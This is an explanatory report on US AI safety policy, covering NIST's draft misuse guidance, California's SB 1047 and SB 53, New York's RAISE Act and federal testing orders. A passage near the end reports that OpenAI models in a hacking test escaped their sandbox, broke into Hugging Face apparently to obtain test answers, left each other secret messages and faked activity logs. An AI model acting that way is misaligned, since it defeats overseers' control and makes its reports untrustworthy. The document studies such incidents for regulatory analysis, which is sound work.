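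The second draft has seven objectives. They are easiest to follow with Heron, the imaginary coding model that illustrated the EU Code:

| Objective | What Heron's developer would do |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify potential misuse risk | Forecast Heron's abilities before training it, describe who might misuse them and how, and estimate the likelihood and impact |
| 2. Plan to manage misuse risk | Decide which safeguards each expected ability would need, and what to do if they prove inadequate |
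| 3. Protect the model from unauthorized access, if necessary | Secure the parameters against outsiders and dishonest employees |
| 4. Measure misuse risk | Test Heron during and after training, and have a "red team" play the part of attackers |
| 5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployments | Add safeguards, assess the remaining risk, and modify or delay the release if that risk is too high |
| 6. Monitor and respond to misuse | Watch for abuse, prepare for incidents and reward people who report flaws |
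| 7. Disclose risk management practices | Publish regular reports and share details with other companies where this is safe |

For the forecast, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends studying "proxy models", which are released models with similar abilities. If criminals have had such a model for a year and gained little from it, a similar test score for Heron is less alarming. This method works least well for the most capable model of its time, because no closely similar model has been released.

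The institute also suggests a margin of safety between the risk a developer measures and the risk it expects in the real world. Suppose Heron's red team has five members who each work 40 hours a week for four weeks, or 800 hours in total. If 1,000 criminals each spend 10 hours looking for a way around the safeguards after the release, they will spend 10,000 hours in total, and they could share what they learn. The institute recommends a larger margin for risks that are more severe or less certain.

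Much of NIST's guidance resembles the EU Code, but a developer may replace any of the recommended practices with its own and need not share its results with any authority.

### Marginal risk

AI 800-1 applies only to marginal risk, the misuse risk that a model adds. To estimate it, the developer compares what attackers could do using the model with what they can already do using search engines, ordinary software and existing models. If 10 of every 100 attempted break-ins succeed with existing tools, and Heron would raise this to 13, its marginal risk is the three additional successes per 100 attempts.

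This approach keeps people from blaming a model for information that anyone can look up. It also matters for open models, whose parameters anyone can download. SIIA supported the approach and quoted a report by another Commerce Department agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration. The agency wanted to avoid restrictions on open models that were "unduly stricter" than those on alternatives with a similar balance of benefits and risks.

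However, the baseline changes as new models are released. Once Heron is available, it counts as an existing tool, so the next developer starts from 13 successes. If that developer's model raises the number to 16, and a third company's model raises it to 19, each company can report that it added only three, even though the three models together have nearly doubled the success rate. Developers could guard against this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year. The institute recommends updating estimates as the wider situation changes, but does not suggest a fixed baseline.

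### What makes misuse hard to measure

The institute frankly lists seven challenges that developers face:

1. People can use a general-purpose model in ways that its developer never considered.
2. The model is only one part of the risk. Many attacks also need equipment, materials or a way to reach the victims.
3. Developers can't reliably predict dangerous capabilities from a model's size, data or training compute.
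4. Testers may lack the time and resources of real attackers, and some realistic tests would be dangerous or unethical.
5. Test results may not carry over to the real world.
6. Few people have the necessary expertise in some threats, and those who do may guard it closely.
7. Safeguards break easily. Rewording a harmful request is often enough, and few methods exist for judging whether safeguards are adequate.

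These problems can cause an assessment to overstate or understate risk. A simple benchmark may suggest a danger that a realistic test does not confirm, and a small red team may miss a weakness that thousands of users later find.

The institute therefore recommends using quick, simple tests mainly to rule dangers out. If Heron fails at simple hacking exercises even when the testers try hard to help it succeed, it will probably fail at a real attack. If it passes or the result is unclear, the developer moves on to slower, more precise tests. An exercise can rule out a danger only if it is no harder than the real attack. The institute sets the same condition for the substitute tasks it gives to red teams.

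### Accidents and loss of control

The two 2024 projects cover different ground, and some risks fit neither:

| | Generative AI Profile | AI 800-1, second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Organisations that develop or use generative AI | First developers of dual-use foundation models |
| Deliberate misuse | Included | The main subject |
| Accidents | Included, for example confabulation | Excluded |
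| Future capabilities | Excluded if speculative | Included if someone could misuse them |
| Loss of control | Not one of the 12 risks | Only in the definition of a covered model |

Suppose a model, without being told to, deceives its developer or resists being shut down. In 2024 NIST would probably have considered this too speculative for the Profile. It doesn't fit AI 800-1 either, because there is no malicious user. The definition of a dual-use foundation model mentions evading human control through deception, so this ability can help bring a model within the guidance, but its seven objectives deal only with people who misuse models.

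The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of highly capable AI, pointed to this gap in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). It called for future guidance on accidents and on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend.

The EU Code goes further here because it covers loss of control and treats the model itself as a possible insider threat. In AI 800-1, an insider is a person who helps develop or deploy the model. The Profile does suggest ensuring that an organisation can deactivate its AI systems when necessary, which would help in either case.

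### What commenters wanted and what changed

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft. Several worried that developers would not know whether it applied to them. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models with tens of billions of parameters. They thought that few of these models, if any, posed serious risks. They suggested that NIST give examples of models the guidance was likely to cover, such as any trained with more than 10^26 operations, and of models it was unlikely to cover, such as those that only handle images.

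They also objected to using risk thresholds in release decisions. A risk threshold for Heron might be one additional hospital attack a year. A capability threshold might be the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, together with the safeguards that this ability would require. Heron's developer can test for that ability, but to estimate the number of additional attacks, it has to guess how many criminals will try. The GovAI researchers wanted the guidance to allow both kinds of threshold.

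They also proposed that developers of the most capable models adopt a safety framework (a written policy on severe risks) and prepare a "safety case" before release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* focused on biology. The center wanted the guidance to cover biological AI models explicitly. It argued that ESM3, the family of protein-design models that the AI Act probably doesn't cover, meets the executive order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. That seems plausible for the version with 98 billion parameters, but the version anyone can download is much too small.

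The center also explained that red-teaming a biological model could produce dangerous information that nobody had before, whereas a chatbot test usually checks whether the model reveals dangerous information that experts already have. It therefore recommended harmless substitute tasks, better cybersecurity and a policy on what testers may publish. It also asked NIST either to cover accidental misuse or to make clear in the title and text that the guidance was only about deliberate misuse.

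Industry groups were more concerned about feasibility. SIIA thought methods for measuring misuse were still at an early stage, and wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. It wanted different treatment for open models, whose developers have less control over later use, and guidance for the other companies in the supply chain. It also feared that people would expect developers to eliminate any possibility of harm. The draft did not require this, since it let each organisation set its own risk tolerance.

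The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) also asked for guidance suited to both open and closed models. The think tank raised the newer concern that misuse could spread through networks of interacting AI systems.

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes in the second draft. NIST added appendices on evaluation methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. It put more emphasis on marginal risk, adapted the text for open models, and described what cloud companies, app stores and others can do. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

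Other commenters got part of what they wanted. In the first draft, NIST advised developers to set a risk threshold for each kind of misuse. In the second, it advises them to match safeguards to expected capabilities, which is close to GovAI's idea. The Johns Hopkins center got an appendix on biology and a footnote that excludes accidents, but NIST kept the title. The guidance still leaves out many smaller specialised models.

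The second draft also weakened the guidance in ways that NIST's list of changes omits. In the first draft, the practice on release decisions was to "only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed", and the options included cancelling a release. In the second, the practice is to "adopt appropriate deployment strategies", and the options listed there are to modify or delay the release. Developers can now follow the guidance without documenting what level of risk they consider unacceptable. The first draft's advice was to rely on independent outside experts for red-teaming, but in the second, independence is one factor among several. The institute kept its advice to halt development if the risk of theft becomes too high.

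### No final version of AI 800-1

The second comment period ended on 15 March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the executive order that commissioned the guidance.

AI 800-1 still seems to be a draft, although NIST has continued to use it. BABL AI's *NIST Releases New Framework to Address Risks of Generative AI* describes it as a final guide that came out in mid-2025. However, the list of news about the institute and its successors on NIST's website, which runs to late November 2026, includes the second draft but no final version. A later NIST plan for AI security controls also refers to "Draft NIST AI 800-1", according to ExecutiveGov.

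### From AI safety to "super intelligence"

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A NIST presentation (2025) describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. According to SSTI, its tasks include developing guidelines on the security of AI systems, helping with voluntary standards, and making voluntary agreements with developers.

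In 2026 the centre changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Dinner (2026), in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*, reports on an executive order in which President Trump renamed artificial intelligence "super intelligence". In recent NIST documents, "SI" therefore means AI in general, including systems far less capable than people.

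ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre's staff were reporting to the White House, that it had no permanent leader and that it had stopped publishing its research. This could matter more for voluntary guidance than for a law, because a company can ignore advice it does not trust but has to obey a regulator even if it doubts the regulator's independence.

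NIST is also revising the 2023 framework, as Dhiman noted in 2026. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from the framework. The same changes to the Generative AI Profile could affect its entries on information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. A company that sells hiring software in the EU would still have to check it for discrimination once the high-risk rules apply.

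Much of the newer work is about measurement. NIST lists a report on the statistics of evaluating language models (AI 800-3) and another on current practices and challenges after a model is deployed (AI 800-4). The centre has also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys products for the federal government, evaluate AI during procurement. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that grades models in selected areas using exclusive data. Keeping test data private can make the results more reliable, because developers can't train their models on the questions.

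Security is another priority for NIST. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reported in May that NIST was preparing a cybersecurity profile for AI and "overlays", which are sets of security measures for different kinds of AI system.

The closest successor to AI 800-1 so far is a draft on measuring uplift, or how much a model improves what people can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft on 24 November, so the centre was still publishing some work. An uplift study is one of the most direct ways to measure marginal risk, because its comparison group has only existing tools. NIST is accepting comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

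## Published safety frameworks in California and New York

California and New York take an approach between NIST's advice and the EU's detailed procedure. Each large developer must write, publish and follow its own safety framework for severe risks. The states can penalise a company that breaks its own framework, but they don't prescribe tests or decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The bill that California's governor vetoed

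California's first attempt, SB 1047, was stricter. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in 2024 to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or attacks that cripple public infrastructure. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train.

Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety and security protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. It would then have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm. It would have had to keep the test results for as long as the model was available, plus five years, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to install safeguards and make the model's actions traceable.

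Reasonable care is a standard from accident law. A court asks what a careful developer would have done in the same position, and it can decide that a company's own protocol was not good enough.

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would also have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or using it for anything beyond training and reasonable evaluation. From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. A new Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and set auditing standards.

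Wiener argued that SB 1047 only asked large AI companies to test their models for catastrophic risks, as they had already promised to do (quoted in CIO Dive). He also pointed to a history of waiting for technology to do harm before acting. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill.

Critics objected to the new liability for harm, the shutdown requirement and a rule that cloud companies must check their customers' identities, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank. The California Chamber of Commerce said the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered the state's position as the global centre of AI. OpenAI also opposed it. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news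 site Mission Local.

Part of this disagreement was about evidence. Legislatures need to act before a model causes a disaster, but in 2024 nobody had reliable methods for measuring these risks. A developer that used the best available tests might still not have known whether a court would call the remaining risk unreasonable.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe. But he objected that a law for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

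These reasons are hard to reconcile with the law he signed a year later, which uses the same compute threshold and also imposes duties that don't depend on the setting in which a model is used. The main change was how much the law required of developers.

### What SB 53 left out

After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. In July 2025, Wiener used the report to turn another of his bills, SB 53, into a transparency measure (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

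| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard the developer must meet | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | The developer's own framework |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban, but the developer describes how it reviews risks before release |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | The developer describes how it uses outside assessors |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
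| Cloud companies | Must check the identity of some customers | No requirement |
| State body | A new board with power to update the rules | The Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the cuts made to SB 53 in the legislature. In July the bill still required independent audits from 2030, protected contractors who reported dangers, and made developers publish their assessments of models they used internally. By September all three provisions were gone, and the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties had risen from $100 million to $500 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) connects the bill's weakening to tech industry lobbying.

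Anthropic supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, still opposed it, and CalChamber wanted further amendments. The committee noted, however, that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest cuts to the bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

### How California defines catastrophic risk

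The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is about "catastrophic risk" only. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

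- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that is available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

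This definition is much narrower than the EU's "systemic risk". Suppose that Heron, the imaginary coding model, was above California's compute line and that criminal gangs used it to break into hospitals. The developer would probably have to assess this scenario under the EU Code but probably not under SB 53, whose clause on cyberattacks covers only those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Here the gangs direct the attacks. The damage must also come from one incident, so 12 attacks that cost $5 million each would be far below the threshold even if the clause applied. Discrimination and manipulation of voters are also outside the definition unless they lead to one of the listed events.

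### What goes into a framework

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. It has to describe the company's approach to ten matters:

1. using national and international standards and industry best practice
2. setting and testing the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying safeguards based on the results
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
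5. using third parties to assess the risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework
7. protecting the parameters of unreleased models against theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure that staff carry out these processes
10. managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around oversight

The list resembles the contents of the EU Code's framework, but the Code also sets minimum standards for many of the items. For example, it specifies the kind of attacker that a company's security must withstand, while in California the company chooses. The committee's analysis describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage these risks. On that reading, a company could state that it does not use outside assessors.

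The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. So a company could relax a rule on 1 March, release a model under the relaxed rule on 2 March, and wait until the end of the month to publish and justify the change.

### Reports at release and on internal use

When a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed version, it must publish a transparency report. Much of the report is basic information, such as the supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. They can put all this in the model card they would probably have published anyway.

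A company may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

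This is an advantage over the EU rules, which leave it unclear whether a model used only to help with research inside the company is covered. The developer must describe in its framework how it assesses internal use, but the section on summaries is weak because it refers to "any" assessments without setting a minimum number or specifying what they must test.

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

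### Employees who report dangers

Few people outside a company can tell whether it did the tests its report describes. SB 53 therefore protects certain employees who report a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate.

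Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. Every quarter, they must share the reports with their directors and officers, but a report does not go to anyone it accuses.

If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. This demanding standard helps employees whose employers give another reason for dismissing them.

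But these protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking, still protects an engineer on another team who reports that the company broke its framework. If the engineer reports a grave danger that breaks no law, the protection is much less certain.

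Unlike the rest of the act, the whistleblower chapter covers dangers from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, not just its frontier models. Safety staff could therefore report a dangerous model that falls below the compute threshold.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. As passed, the bill was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It required large developers to write and follow a safety protocol, and barred them from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain weapons or from a model acting on its own.

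Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that lawmakers would change it through a second bill, called a chapter amendment. New York governors often make such deals. Hochul's approval memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), described the agreed changes, including a new state office to receive incident reports. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules.

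Lawmakers introduced the amendments on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to the law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the amendments replaced much of the RAISE Act's text with language from California's law. They also removed the ban on deploying models with unreasonable risks. Large developers will instead publish safety frameworks, much as they do in California. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the two laws still differ in a few important ways.

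The main difference may be who runs the system. New York's new office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Polk. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* requires large frontier developers to file disclosure statements with the office, which will publish a list of those that have filed. California has no such register, so a Californian who wants to know which companies consider themselves covered has to search their websites for frameworks.

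Illinois's frontier law also covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI.

### The first year under SB 53

The legislature noted in the act that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. OpenAI already had its Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the new law in December 2025.

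Within six weeks, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation, alleging that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having "high" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring extra safeguards against a misaligned model at that level. OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan (2026)).

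In this dispute, publication let an outside group compare the company's promise with its account of the release and object within days. But the company had written the promise and was also the first to interpret its unclear wording.

A much more serious event followed in the summer, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in an isolated environment, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetched software packages and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test (KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack.

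OpenAI disclosed the hack on 21 July. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report under SB 53. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the act.

The official's answer largely follows from the definition of a critical safety incident. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. In the 2025 amendments, legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to cases of actual harm.

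The definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The act excludes evaluations designed to elicit this deception. KQED reads the exclusion as covering the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. A report by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published after the hearing, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. One could reasonably argue that the incident was reportable, although OpenAI could reply that it did not make a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage more likely.

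Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That is plausible under the bill's reporting and security duties. Its ban on dangerous uses is a weaker basis, because it exempted reasonable evaluation, and a court would have had to decide whether this test was reasonable. A yearly audit might have found the flaw in the test environment, but it could easily have missed it.

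### OpenAI's request and the Attorney General's lawsuit

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura thought the costs could form a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller rivals, but also that the safeguards might be necessary. Small companies would not have to pay these costs if the new duties applied only to large developers, as the framework duty does.

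California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the hack in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). His office was also monitoring whether AI companies complied with California law.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, that this makes the company a public nuisance, and that its promises about safety were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had added since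 the incident.

The remedies help explain the choice of public nuisance law. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, while SB 53 provides only a capped civil penalty for developers that violate it. SB 53's duties add to those in other laws, so older laws like public nuisance remain in place.

MLex (2026) reports that other attorneys general are also looking at their consumer protection laws. Some observers doubt that these laws fit an accident during internal testing of a product that nobody had bought.

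### Whether publication disciplines developers

The case for frameworks is strongest where a company has made a clear promise. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its own policy mostly risked embarrassment. In California it now risks a penalty, and its safety staff can report the breach to the state. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, add that the evidence companies disclose can inform later laws. They argue that because AI changes so fast, legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. This is a good argument for a first law, and they think more laws should follow SB 53.

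The law can discourage specific safety commitments because it punishes companies for breaking promises but not for making weak ones. Suppose one company promises that outside experts will test every new model for four weeks, and another writes that it uses outside experts "where appropriate". Both release a model after a one-week internal test. The first has broken its framework and may have to pay a penalty. The second has probably complied, even though it did the same testing. A cautious lawyer would advise both to use the vaguer wording next time.

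KQED cites a Future of Life Institute index which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development at certain danger levels. This does not show that SB 53 was the cause. Competition would give companies the same incentive, since pausing puts a company at a disadvantage whether or not a law enforces the promise. But SB 53 did not prevent the changes, because it lets a developer lower its own standard if it publishes the change and a justification.

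But publication can also create some pressure against vague promises. Customers and investors can compare frameworks, and a company whose promises are much vaguer than its rivals' may have to explain why. This pressure works better for getting companies to run tests than for getting them to run good ones, because readers can see that a company used outside evaluators, but usually not whether the evaluators had enough time or access.

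For example, METR and Redwood Research could examine OpenAI's internal events in their investigation of the Hugging Face hack because the company gave them access, although SB 53 did not require it to. They agreed to look at only 18 days and not to examine how effectively OpenAI had responded. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, well before that period began.

Mandatory audits would help with access, but the version that legislators removed from SB 53 would not have fixed vague promises. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* analysis of July 2025, auditors would have assessed whether developers complied with their own protocols. An auditor who reads that a company tests its models "where appropriate" has very little to check. To make audits useful, the state would also have to require minimum commitments, such as outside testing before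 release or a risk level at which the company must stop.

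## Federal testing and legislation in the United States

The federal government has tried two ways to find out what the most capable models can do. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on them. President Trump revoked that order in 2025, and in June 2026 he invited developers to let the government test their models instead. Ten days later, his administration used export controls against two of Anthropic's models, and the company took both offline. Several bills in Congress would give the government clearer powers, but none had become law by early December 2026.

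### Compulsory reports under the 2023 order

A president who wants to impose duties on private companies needs a power that Congress has already granted. For the reporting rules in Executive Order 14110, Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president make sure industry can supply the country's defence. The text in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from developers of potential "dual-use" models, those that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. They had to tell the government about:

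- any training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's parameters, and how they kept them from being stolen
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer

NIST was to write guidance on the tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of whatever tests they had run on four dangers: helping non-state groups get biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons would have had nothing to report on that danger. The reporting section also did not give the government power to stop a release.

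The interim rule relied on training compute alone, with a main threshold of 10^26 operations. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* points out that the rule did not expressly require a model to meet the order's definition of dual-use. Read literally, the rule covered harmless models above the threshold but not dangerous ones just below it.

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and total capacity. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second in one data centre, or about 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15. At 40% of its peak, such a cluster would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Officials could therefore have learned of a major training run from the developer,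 the owner of the chips or the cloud company.

Critics doubted that the Defense Production Act was meant to authorise AI testing and reporting rules. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, stressed that broad worries about "societal harms", including discrimination and job losses, had driven the order, while those rules rested on a defence law. That is a fair description of the order as a whole, but the reporting section was closer to the law's purpose because it mostly required information about weapons, hacking and the theft of models.

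No court had to settle the question, because Trump rescinded the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Voluntary testing under the 2026 order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns cyber defence, but section 3 sets up a testing scheme for new models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to do two things, in consultation with the White House and NIST.

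First, they had to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

Second, they had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company can ask whether a model it is developing is covered. If so, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. An earlier outline gave the government 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

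The trusted partners are included to give defenders a head start. Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary coding model, plans to give it to makers of hospital software on 1 September. The government could have access from 2 August. The software makers could then use Heron to find and fix flaws in their products before criminals get it. The order also created a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for such flaws and the distribution of patches.

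The 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. But 30 days is a maximum, so a company that offered two days would still fit the wording. The order also does not specify when the period would start if a developer released a model directly to the public.

| | Order 14110 (2023) | Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
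| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | Models above a classified threshold of cyber capability |
| Main dangers | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence on events, self-replication | Cyberattacks |
| What the government gets | The developer's reports and test results | Access to the model |
| When | From the planning of the training run | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |

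Under the newer scheme, officials can test the model themselves, whereas the 2023 order gave them only the developer's account. A threshold based on capability also covers an efficient model that took relatively little compute to train. But the scheme would not cover a model that was excellent at designing viruses and poor at hacking, and a company can decline to take part.

The order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or "preclearance" for new models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warns that companies could nevertheless come to feel they have to follow the scheme. For example, a developer that skipped the tests might find it harder to sell to federal agencies or to explain itself after an incident.

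### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

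On 29 September the White House presented another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with AI companies. On that occasion, the vice president praised working with the industry rather than regulating it (Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Two weeks later, the text was still not public. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system and asks which models it covers, who can read the framework, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters in practice because Britain's AI Security Institute tests American models before release. It helped test Fable 5, one of the two models that the government restricted in June.

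### The NSA's role and the case for secrecy

Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order* criticises the order for letting the NSA's director make the final decision on which models meet the threshold of a classified benchmark that the agency helps write. Outsiders cannot check whether the benchmark is good or whether the agency applied it equally to competing companies.

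The NSA also has an interest in the outcome, because part of its work is breaking into foreign computer systems and a model that finds unknown flaws is valuable for that. The order says the government's access must be subject to confidentiality and "use" requirements. Without the framework, outsiders cannot tell whether those requirements stop the agency from using a developer's unreleased model in its own operations.

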